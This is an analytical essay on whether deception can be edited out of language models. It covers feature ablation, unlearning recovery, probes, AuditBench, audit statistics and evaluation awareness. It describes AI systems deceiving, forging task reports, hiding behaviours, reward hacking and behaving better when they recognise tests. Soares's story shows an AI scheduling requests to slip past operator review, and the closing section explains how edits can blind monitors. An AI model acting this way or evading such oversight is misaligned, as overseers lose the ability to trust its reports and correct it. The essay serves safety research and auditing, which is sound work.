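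In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko tested whether deception returns in DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko ablated up to 50 SAE latents that were more active on false statements than on true ones, fine-tuned the model for five passes through 1,000 false statements, and searched for such latents again. The "deception score" fell after each ablation and recovered during each retraining, often above its earlier level. Over the ten cycles, perplexity rose from about 41.5 to 56.5, so the model also got worse at predicting ordinary text.

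Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the model and entangled with its general abilities. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because training only on false statements would teach almost any model to produce them, including one that had never done so. To show that something survived the ablation, the experiment would have to compare how quickly the edited model relearned the behaviour with how quickly a model that never had it learned it.

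The rise in perplexity has a similar problem. Most of it came during retraining, and fifty training passes over a narrow set of false statements might have done the same damage without any ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that ablating random features would have been a useful control.

The score itself doesn't measure lying. It compares a latent's highest activation on deceptive text with its average on truthful text:

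$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{\max f \text{ on deceptive text}}{\text{mean } f \text{ on truthful text} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A latent that activates identically on both kinds of text, with an average activation of 1 and a maximum of 5, scores about 5. A score that returns to its old level is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's answers became more deceptive. An 82-million-parameter model is also barely capable of strategic deception.

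In a failed first attempt, Kapelko blocked the same latents throughout the experiment, and perplexity jumped to 120 after the first retraining. Five passes of fine-tuning had changed the model's activations so much that the old SAE dictionary no longer fitted them. A developer who keeps an SAE-based edit running after an update could therefore be suppressing the wrong latents, and would need to search for the right ones again as well as retest the model.

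### What attempts to remove knowledge suggest

There is much better evidence that knowledge can return after removal than that deception can. In another 2024 project from MATS, Deeb and Roger applied existing unlearning methods and then recovered 88% of the model's original accuracy. They tested facts that the recovery step hadn't supplied, so the model had probably kept them. Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data brought it back.

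Deeb and Roger also warn that experiments can overestimate how durable unlearning is if they test facts taught through extra fine-tuning instead of facts learned in pretraining. The most successful edits in the earlier sections removed misbehaviour that researchers had recently fine-tuned into a model. If dispositions behave like facts in this respect, deception learned over a long training run will be harder to remove than those results suggest.

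In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Some scored close to 25% on a multiple-choice exam, the score expected from guessing. But the news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. The methods that produced very low exam scores appeared to work like a backdoor, with cybersecurity text triggering a disturbance in the model's computation, so the low scores reflected this disturbance more than any loss of knowledge.

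Other 2026 work found that the result depends heavily on the test. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), an edit to Qwen3.5-4B cut the rate at which the model complied with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same subject fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%, because the model had mostly learned to refuse. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested successful forgetting but tougher ones did not confirm it.

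Under the definition in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), this is not hiding, because knowledge counts as concealed only if someone can recover it without changing the weights. The paper therefore classes two common unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, as erasure, and its own internal test for hidden knowledge also found nothing after unlearning. 凤凰网 instead describes NPO as letting the answer form midway through the model and blocking it near the output. The two accounts conflict partly because they use different tests. The narrower definition makes sense if nobody will train the model again, but an auditor can seldom be sure of that.

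Some tests may also overestimate how much knowledge survives. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, so a test may have taught the model the knowledge it seems to recover. This objection also applies to Kapelko's retraining on false statements, but much less to the 14 models, because comparing the probabilities of existing answers doesn't add information to them.

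An edit can keep both knowledge and a disposition to deceive out of a model's answers while leaving them in the weights. Unlearning is supposed to remove hazardous facts, but an honest model can still know everything about lying. Finding traces of deception inside an edited model therefore doesn't prove that the edit failed. The auditor needs to know whether the model will act on them.

A disposition to deceive may in some ways be harder to remove than knowledge. A model that has truly lost an obscure technical fact usually can't work it out again from general knowledge, but a model that can predict what a user will believe, and that gets higher scores for reporting success, has most of what it needs to learn to lie again. It might not even need a dedicated deception feature. Unrelated training can restore hazardous knowledge by accident, while training that rewards completed tasks could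 directly reinforce deception.

Removal can work when developers plan for it before training. Researchers at Anthropic routed each hazardous subject to its own module during training. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed the capability about as well as never training on that data, with no loss of general performance. An unlearning method applied after training only suppressed the same knowledge. A likely reason, given in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), is that ordinary models aren't organised in a way that suits precise removal afterwards.

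Developers probably could not isolate deception like this, because they would have to recognise the data that teaches it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a Gemini model had acquired through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The traits included confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering out examples with unwanted traits often worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not. If deception spreads in the same way, fine-tuning a repaired agent on answers that contain no visible lies could make it deceptive again.

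## Whether deception could go on without a deception feature

Some researchers think a model might deceive using only abilities it also needs for honest work. An auditor would then have no deception feature to find. This problem would be more basic than redundant features or later training, which can both defeat a repair even though there is a feature to delete.

### An adviser who never lies

Suppose a financial adviser earns $500 for selling fund A and $100 for selling fund B. Both funds have returned 6% a year before fees, but B charges less and is better for the client. The adviser can describe A alone or describe both, and predicts how the client will respond:

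| What the adviser describes | Client buys A | Client buys B | Expected commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 70% | 0% | 0.7 × 500 = $350 |
| Both funds | 20% | 70% | 0.2 × 500 + 0.7 × 100 = $170 |

An adviser who wants the commission describes only A. The client leaves with the false belief that A is the best choice, although everything the adviser said was true. If the firm instead pays $300 for either sale, describing only A is worth $210 and describing both is worth $270, so the same adviser, reasoning in the same way, tells the client about B.

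The two conversations differ only in the adviser's pay. In both, the adviser pursues a goal, predicts what the client will believe, and chooses words accordingly. Deleting the adviser's ability to predict beliefs would stop the omission, but honest advice depends on that ability too.

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, break strategic deception down in a similar way. They think it requires an AI to model the world, itself and the user, and to pursue long-term goals. If someone is monitoring the AI's written reasoning, the AI also has to hide some of that reasoning. They expect language models to already have most of these abilities, at least to some degree.

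### Soares's argument

*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) argues that training a model to avoid deceptive thoughts does not remove its reason to deceive. Whether deceiving the operators would serve the model's objectives is a fact about the world, and a good general problem-solver tends to discover such facts and use them.

Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that sends experiments to a human-run biology lab. Its training has produced internal mechanisms that shut down deceptive thoughts as they begin. The AI notices that longer instructions lead to longer delays, and estimates a more than 1% chance that the next set will tie up the lab for 200 years. The delays happen because operators read long instructions before approving them. But thinking about how to avoid review would count as deceptive, so the AI can't pursue that explanation.

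The AI can still treat the delays as a technical problem. It finds that they depend partly on how unusual the instructions are, but then its reasoning stalls because the mechanisms shut down the next thoughts. A process that monitors stalled work then tries a method that has succeeded elsewhere, translating the problem into an abstract graph and searching for a solution. The graph contains a node for each operator and numbers for how carefully each one checks the AI's work. The search finds a schedule of about a dozen small requests, followed by the long one on a particular weekday. This gets the instructions past the operators without any thought that the mechanisms detect as deceptive.

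The adviser could get around a repair more simply. Suppose an auditor deletes a feature for keeping clients ignorant of better products. The adviser can still see from the sales records that calls about one fund are shorter and earn more. If it is trying to be efficient, it would stop mentioning the other fund, B, without considering what the client believes.

A developer could try to block the graph search too, but Soares points out that this might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. Soares sees two solutions. Developers can ensure that deception doesn't serve the model's goals, as the flat $300 does for the adviser. Or they can prevent the model from ever combining its abilities deceptively, which would take a much deeper understanding of the model than penalising bad thoughts does. Deleting a feature attempts the second solution without that understanding.

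Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real AI systems to reason differently, but he thinks any other way of organising their reasoning would have some similar weakness. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI would resort to a graph search instead of something more mundane, and Soares agreed that the question was fair. The adviser's short calls are one mundane alternative, and they make the argument more plausible because the model wouldn't have to monitor its own blocked thoughts.

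### How well the premises hold up

The argument assumes that deception is still rewarded after the repair. It can be, since the agent that forged the return label scored higher on task completion than the one that admitted the problem. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton disputes a stronger version of this premise, in which a model pursues long-term goals and understands its own situation well enough to deceive its developers during training. He argues that these properties are very unlikely to appear in pretraining and unlikely to develop in a dangerous order afterwards. Even if that is right, the adviser needs only a goal that lasts one conversation in order to deceive.

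Soares also assumes that blocking the recognisable form of a behaviour leaves other routes open, and there is some experimental support for this. Smith and colleagues describe a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which got past the monitor and kept its reward high. However, this behaviour came from training and may have involved no planning by the model, and Smith and colleagues suspect that it was a learned reflex.

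Such evasion isn't inevitable. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which penalising written plans to cheat taught models to obscure their reasoning. It also cites work in which researchers trained against a deception probe and could prevent a similar problem by limiting how much training changed the model or by adjusting the weight of the penalty.

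An older example shows that deception doesn't require thought. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recounts that in 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. The program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and resume afterwards. The post therefore describes deception as a property of the environment and its overseer more than of the organisms.

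But something in those organisms must have distinguished the test from ordinary life, and disabling it would have stopped the trick, at least until another mutation let them use a different cue. The loan model must likewise have responded to nationality or something correlated with it. A model can therefore lack a deception feature and still have a part worth editing, though a search for "deception" might not find it.

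The least supported premise is that a model would notice that its thoughts were blocked and work around the block. The closest evidence is that Llama 3.3 70B occasionally recovered from steering, but it may have been reacting mostly to its own off-topic text. None of the editing experiments in the earlier sections showed a model solving the same problem in another form because its deception feature was gone.

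### Beliefs and aims may have no single location

Calling the adviser's omission deceptive means claiming that the adviser knows B is better, wants the larger commission, and leaves B out so that the client will buy A. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats such claims as tools for prediction. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has that belief. An internal representation of the belief might be enough to show that the system has it, but isn't necessary.

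They illustrate the gap with a chess program. The program might often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent could learn to expect them. But it may choose each move by searching through possible continuations, with nothing inside it that represents discovered attacks in general. Angelou and Smith borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. An auditor who inspected every number in the adviser's table and then asked where the deception was could be making the same mistake.

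The chess search example shows only that regular behaviour can exist without a dedicated internal part. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work like a chess search, and they regard whether deception in language models has such a part as an empirical question. They expect simpler, reflexive kinds of deception to depend on separate mechanisms with little in common.

Even if the relevant states exist, they are hard to identify. Someone who knows two of the three things, an agent's beliefs, its goals and its actions, can often infer the third. With animals, researchers can usually guess the goal, such as food or escape. With a language model, they may know only the action. A model that recommends A could be trying to earn the commission or to be brief, or it might believe A is better because of its prompt.

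Prompts seem able to change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When Gemini had been given less plausible roles, telling it that it could stop almost always worked. If a prompt had similarly convinced an adviser model that fund A was better, deleting a deception feature would do nothing, and the model would need correct information about the funds.

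In the comments on *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Smith adds the case of a bullshitter, who says whatever the listener wants to hear without knowing or caring whether it is true. An adviser like this never compares the sales pitch with the facts, so an auditor looking for a conflict between belief and statement would find none.

Defining deception purely by behaviour avoids these questions, but Thormann objects in *Defining Strategic Deception* (2026) that such definitions give researchers little idea which internal mechanisms to look for. These definitions also include simple and less dangerous cases.

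The conceptual objection is a much bigger problem for certifying that a model is honest than for editing it. An auditor who finds no deception feature can't conclude that the model is honest, but one who finds a direction that reduces deception can use it without a theory of belief. A commenter put a similar point to Angelou and Smith, who had given refusal as an example of a behaviour with a usable direction. Smith agreed that some mental states may have equally convenient counterparts in the model, and objected only to assuming that all of them do.

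### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doesn't expect current research methods, including interpretability, to provide highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against. Proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception is especially hard, because an auditor who finds none may have overlooked one.

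A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposed that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Someone replied that even parts that make sense individually might produce something unexpected together, which is close to Soares's worry.

Nanda doesn't claim that deception lacks features, and guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner part of a model and not to its long tail of messy special cases. The post is about detection, but Nanda wrote in the comments that making an AI incapable of even imitating a deceptive human is probably impossible and probably undesirable. Nanda recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several, and told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works.

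### Editing the goal instead

One reply to Soares is that goals may have features too. An auditor who can't find a deception feature in the adviser's table could look for a feature for the goal of earning the commission. Suppressing that feature would remove the adviser's reason to mislead, however it might have misled.

The experimental support comes from the auditing-game model, in which researchers had planted a goal. Suppressing the features for reward-model biases weakened some of the trained behaviour, but the chocolate habit mostly did not depend on those features. It is still conjecture that the goals behind deception that nobody planted have features an auditor could find and edit.

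The goal may also be one the developer wants. The agent that forged the label was apparently trying to complete its errand, and an agent without that goal would be useless. The developer would want it to care about completing errands but to care more about reporting accurately, and deletion doesn't address that balance.

### Signals that current models do carry

There is much better evidence that current models often contain readable signals when they mislead. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple material and tested them on harder cases, including a simulated trader that hides its use of inside information. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the result as evidence that probes can generalise from plain falsehoods to strategic deception. But Nanda, asked about this work, said he would be "shocked" if probes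 gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows one way a probe can fail even though the signal is still in the model. In its task, a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't separate the true answer from the answer the task calls for, because the two always match in those conversations. On conversations with rivals, such probes scored near zero, which means they took the opposite of the true answer to be the truth. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored a perfect 1.000, even on a model that had learned through reward training to lie to rivals every time.

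The adviser is a harder case because every statement the adviser makes is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that many so-called deception probes are in effect trained to detect lies. In *AgentDecept*, the falsification probe caught 56.8% of the misleading Gemini runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at one that flagged 1%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% at the 2% threshold. Most of the positive examples were falsifications, so these results are weak evidence of how well either detector catches omissions.

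Being able to read a signal also doesn't mean it should be deleted. If a probe on the adviser's activations detects the knowledge that B is better, deleting that knowledge would produce an adviser who sincerely recommends A. This evidence therefore supports monitoring more than editing. The best support for editing is Luikham's experiment, in which steering greatly reduced omissions as well as fabrications.

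### Making deception cost more

An incomplete measure can still change which choice is worth more to the adviser. Suppose the adviser's firm detects one in five omissions and fines the adviser $1,000 for each one it detects. Describing only A is then worth $350 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $150 on average, less than the $170 for describing both, so the adviser does better by telling the client about B.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a version of this in training. A probe flagged answers that looked deceptive and sent them to a careful reviewer, while a cheaper reviewer, who tended to prefer convincing lies, judged the rest. Both reviewers were simulated. A lie beat the truthful answer in about 73% of comparisons if the probe missed it and about 12% if the probe caught it. If the probe catches a share $p$ of lies, a lie wins with probability

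$$0.73\,(1 - p) + 0.12\,p = 0.73 - 0.61\,p$$

which falls below one half once $p$ exceeds about 0.38. A probe that misses most lies could therefore still make honesty the better strategy on average, though a model might learn which lies escape.

With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 14% in the largest (405 billion). This is encouraging for larger models, but 14% is still a lot. When the probe's training data didn't match the new task, false alarms could also rise to impractical levels.

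This experiment changed the rewards, not the model's features. It is conjecture that suppressing a feature would also make deception take more work. Suppression might force the model to take a longer route, as in Soares's story, where the graph search needed extra computing power. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models still struggled to carry out complex deceptive plans without writing out their reasoning, so a longer route might leave more text for a monitor to check. In the suppression experiments, steering just before the commitment to deceive slightly lowered the rate of deception, but the experiments didn't measure whether the remaining deception took more work. Any advantage for monitoring could shrink as models do more reasoning without writing it down.

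## How an auditor would check that the behaviour is gone

Suppose the auditor edits the agent that forged the return label and then repeats the errand, and this time the agent honestly reports that the attachment was unreadable. This is only one success, on the same errand the auditor used to design the edit. Before certifying the agent, the auditor needs to test it in situations that weren't used to design the edit, check whether the edit damaged anything else, and estimate how often the agent might still lie.

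### A test plan

The auditor should write down the list of tests before seeing any results, so that nobody can quietly drop a test with a disappointing result. Failures in the earlier experiments suggest at least six tests.

| Test | What the auditor does | What a bad result could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen scenarios | Sets up kinds of failure that played no part in the search or the edit, such as a declined payment | The edit works only for unreadable files |
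| Random features | Edits random features by the same amount | Any disturbance of that size reduces lying |
| Several strengths | Raises the strength from zero until the text breaks down | The edit works only in a narrow range, or only by making the agent incoherent |
| Capability tests | Checks general knowledge, long tasks, scam detection and password-keeping | The agent has lost abilities it needs for honest work |
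| Retraining | Trains the edited agent further and tests it again | The lying returns |
| Earlier evaluations | Repeats every safety test that the original agent passed | The edit has weakened another safeguard |

The edited agent is a new model, so it needs its own results for the last row, which is easy to skip because the original agent already has those results. Suppressing the refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, would have weakened a defence against misuse, but the model would still have passed a test of accuracy.

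Ablating a random latent that is inactive during the errand changes nothing, so comparing the real edit with it unfairly makes the real edit look good. The auditor should choose random latents that are active on the same tokens, and check that ablating them moves the residual stream about as far as the real edit does. Luikham's control showed that random directions alone can turn many fabrications into honest answers.

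The retraining test needs a comparison with a similar model that never forged anything, which Kapelko's experiment lacked. If the edited agent goes back to forging labels after 10 training steps and the comparison model needs 200, the edit probably left most of the mechanism in place. Training the edited agent on ordinary data unrelated to honesty is also worthwhile, because developers are most likely to do that after the audit.

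### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the edited agent lies on a share $p$ of errands, independently each time. The chance of seeing no lies in $n$ errands is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any value of $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%, so the highest remaining value satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

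The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean trials, the agent could still be lying on 1% of errands, which would mean 100 false reports a day if it ran 10,000 errands daily. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean trials. The exact formula is more accurate for small samples. Eight clean trials give a bound of about 31%, which is also the highest success rate compatible with *Rift*'s zero corrections in eight attempts.

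A few trials can show that an edit helped without showing that the lying has stopped. If the original agent forged the label half the time, it would have only a 0.4% chance of producing eight honest runs without the edit. After eight honest runs, the auditor could therefore be confident that the edit reduced the lying, but the upper bound on the remaining rate of lies would still be 31%. If the original agent lied on only 2% of errands, even 100 honest runs would be weak evidence that the edit worked, because the unedited agent had a 13% chance of the same result. So the auditor should first confirm that the original agent lies often on the test errands.

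The formula also assumes independent trials, but 300 runs might consist of ten errands repeated thirty times each. If the agent always lies on a fifth of all errands and never on the rest, a random sample of ten would miss every bad one 11% of the time, and the auditor would then see 300 honest reports. With the same number of runs, it would be better to test more errands and repeat each one fewer times.

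The bound is looser still if the grader misses some lies. A grader that catches a share $s$ of lies finds them at a rate of $sp$, so the bound becomes roughly $3/(sn)$. At $s = 0.6$, the lie rate could be as high as about 1.7% even if the grader finds no lies in 300 runs.

Choosing the best of many settings can distort the result more than any of this. Suppose an edit does nothing and the agent lies on 10% of errands. A test of 20 errands will still show no lies 12% of the time. If the auditor tries 20 combinations of layer and strength that all do nothing, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one shows no lies is about 93%. The auditor can try as many settings as they like, but has to test the best one again on new errands.

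Even a perfect calculation applies only to the kinds of errands that the auditor sampled. An agent that lies only about medical records, or only when it believes that nobody is checking, could pass 30,000 tests involving shipping labels.

### Deciding what counts as a lie

An auditor can check for the forged label by comparing the agent's report with the file it sent, without having to work out what the agent believed or intended. Certifying that the agent is free of strategic deception is much harder, because the auditor needs test cases in which a model was definitely deceiving someone and others in which it definitely wasn't.

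Smith and colleagues think the field lacks such cases for three reasons. An apparent strategy may be a reflex, the model may be playing a role that the prompt gave it, and the prompt may have changed what the model treats as true. They find the role-play problem even in MASK, a benchmark that xAI uses in its risk management framework. Herbster and colleagues used steering to raise Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. But MASK instructs the model to be dishonest, so some of the gain could come from a weaker tendency to follow the assigned role. That makes the gain doubtful evidence about lies the model would choose to tell on its own.

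Researchers have five partial ways round the shortage:

- They can look for statements the model believes to be false and ignore its intent. This avoids one hard question but still requires knowing what the model believes, and it would pass the financial adviser who misleads clients using only true statements.
- They can take labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for the models of late 2025, but not a complete answer for later ones.
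- They can train model organisms to deceive. The trainer knows what the training rewarded, but it is no easier to establish what such a model believes or wants.
- They can collect deception from everyday use. The cases are realistic, but nobody set them up so that the truth would be known.
- They can develop a method on simple cases and hope that it carries over to harder ones. This has often worked in machine learning, but checking that it worked takes some of the hard cases they were missing.

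An auditor who has few examples of strategic deception can't make up for the shortage by adding reflexive lies to the test set. The two may have little in common inside the model, so an edit could remove one and leave the other. With 500 reflexive lies and five strategic ones, an edit that removed every reflexive lie but none of the strategic ones would still have a 99% success rate.

In practice, an auditor can certify a narrower claim and support it with records, such as "This agent did not misreport the outcome of 3,000 varied errands." Certifying that the agent is not deceptive would depend on labels that mostly don't exist yet.

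### Whether model organisms are realistic

Model organisms give the auditor a known fault to remove, but the training that creates the fault can make it unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed this with 33 model organisms based on seven models. They ran each organism and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations across samples at each of the first five tokens. These averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it.

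In one test, researchers asked a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When they steered the model by amplifying the difference between its activations and the original model's, its answer was about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks. They then gave a GPT-5 agent results like these and asked it to work out what each fine-tuned model had learned. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general objective as agents that could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

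A form of overfitting may explain the constant difference. Every fine-tuning example shares some idea, such as investment, so the model may learn to keep that idea active all the time. Removing the difference made the fine-tuned models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation.

This weakens the evidence from the most successful repairs in the earlier experiments, several of which used models fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice. The feature may have been easy to find because narrow training left such obvious traces. Ablating a signal that is always active is also simpler than ablating one that appears only when an agent has a failure it could hide. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, though in some cases it also weakened the intended behaviour. An auditor who wants a harder test can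 use models trained on such a mixture.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country, and deliberately varied the training. Half the models learned the behaviour from 40,000 invented documents describing it, and half from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. At first, many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods of different strength. They made 56 models in total, one for each combination of behaviour, method of training it in and method of suppressing confessions.

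The models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and more likely to confess even after being trained not to. An auditor who tested a method only on document-trained models would therefore overestimate how well it works, possibly by a lot. The most effective tool in the benchmark found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on these models, but its advantage largely disappeared on demonstration-trained models with the stronger training against confession.

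### When the model recognises the test

If an agent lies less when it recognises a test, an edit can lower the lie rate an auditor measures just by making the agent recognise more tests. Suppose the agent lies on 10% of the errands it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half the auditor's errands as tests, the auditor will measure a lie rate of 5.5%. If the edit leaves both rates unchanged but makes the agent more suspicious, so that it recognises 95% of the errands, the measured rate falls to 1.45%. The auditor would report that the edit had removed nearly three-quarters of the lying, although users would see no improvement.

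An edit meant to remove deception could plausibly also change how often the model recognises tests. A feature for suspicion, for example, might help a model hide something from a user and notice that a scenario is artificial, so suppressing it could affect both. The auditor therefore has to measure evaluation awareness before and after the edit.

Searching the agent's answers for remarks about being tested isn't enough. In an August 2026 study, Heidari and colleagues compared what six open-weight models represent internally with what they write. They used 16 pairs of short prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025), with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt gave a direction for evaluation awareness. At each model's best layer,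 this direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing.

A judging model then scored the six models' answers to 1,000 MASK prompts from 0 to 3 for how clearly they showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The correlation between the internal signal and the score was below 0.19 at every layer.

Some of that gap arises because so few answers had a score above 0. In Olmo3-32B, only 6.1% did, so the rank correlation would have been only about 0.4 even if the internal signal had ranked all of those answers above all the others. Still, the signal was almost useless for predicting which answers would mention a test. The better evidence for this is that in four of the six models, the direction's highest correlation was below the highest one for random directions.

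Heidari and colleagues also followed the Olmo models through training. The distinction between tests and real use was already present after pretraining, became clearer with supervised fine-tuning, and barely changed direction afterwards. A developer is therefore unlikely to avoid the problem by skipping a late stage of training.

Models' awareness of being tested already affects formal assessments. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. That evaluator could detect the awareness because the model mentioned it, but in Claude Mythos Preview, most signs of evaluation awareness were unstated.

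Making tests more realistic is a partial remedy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to look for unstated awareness of being tested in Anthropic's models. The descriptions mentioned this awareness more often on test transcripts than on real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. The researchers couldn't check the descriptions against what the model believed, since nobody can observe that directly, but both differences were in the expected direction.

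### Temporary edits as a diagnostic tool

The auditor can also use steering to turn down the evaluation-awareness direction during the test and see whether the agent behaves worse. If the edited agent lies on 1% of errands normally and 9% with its awareness suppressed, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. The auditor needs to steer along a random direction at the same strength for comparison here too, because steering can make a model careless, and a careless agent also files false reports.

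Anthropic used steering in this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites this work as a case where a simple technique was more effective than complex ones.

Confirming that the model is no longer aware of being tested is harder. Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models towards the evaluation side and raised the average score for stated awareness by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the score, because it was already close to zero. If an auditor tries to suppress awareness and the model doesn't mention a test, that is therefore little evidence that the steering worked. If the lying doesn't increase either, the auditor can't tell whether the agent's honesty doesn't depend on awareness or the steering failed.

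A temporary edit is much easier to get right than a permanent repair. Damage to the model's knowledge or fluency is acceptable, since nobody will deploy the result. The edit also doesn't have to work every time, because a single revealing answer can give the auditor something to investigate by other means. Temporary edits are probably the best use for the honesty directions from the earlier experiments. But a steered model can exaggerate, as Glover's battery salesman did, so the auditor has to check anything it admits.

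AuditBench tests whether such edits help in a whole investigation. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool available to the investigator | Success rate |
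|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and many generated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many raw text completions | 58.0% |

With the three best tools, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts and the investigator reads the target's responses, without examining its internals. Some prompts prefill the answer, which forces the target to begin its reply with particular words. The tools' advantage seems to come from the variety, since the same techniques without the second model did no better than chat.

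Honesty steering made the investigator perform worse, even though it could still see the ordinary answer next to the steered one. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone, but the investigator used them too little, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or failed to guess correctly from it. SAEs also gave little benefit on any type of model.

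Herbster and colleagues later gave the investigator their own honesty steering tool. On the models trained on invented documents, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in about 80% to 90% of attempts with this tool, compared with about 40% with the original one. Herbster's team had computed their direction from the normal Llama model's honest and dishonest answers, so it still worked after the fine-tuning that planted the behaviour. The steering method also differed, with the original tool adding a fixed vector to every token at layer 40 and the newer one using the team's threshold methods, which had worked best around layer 26.

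This large improvement shows that the earlier failure came from that steering tool, not from steering in general. But the result covers only the easier half of the benchmark. On the same models, raw text completions had revealed the behaviour in 82.6% to 86.6% of attempts without access to activations. Good honesty steering may therefore be about as useful as good prompting on these models, and its value on the harder ones is less certain.

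A researcher could use the same benchmark to test a repair by editing one of the 56 models to remove its hidden behaviour, then running the investigator on it again with its best tools. If the investigator still finds the behaviour, the repair has failed. A failed search is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the investigator finds some behaviours much more reliably than others. With chat alone, it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but undue deference to users in only 17 of 64. Even sixteen failed searches for the same behaviour may all have failed because of the same weakness in the investigator.

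### Edits that blind a monitor

Deleting a deception feature can also disable the monitor that would have detected any remaining deception. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes this kind of monitor. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by copying the answer key. The researchers found it in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on common agent benchmarks. They averaged activations on simple code examples and subtracted one average from another to get a direction that tracks cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection. Probes built on this direction caught cases that a language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning.

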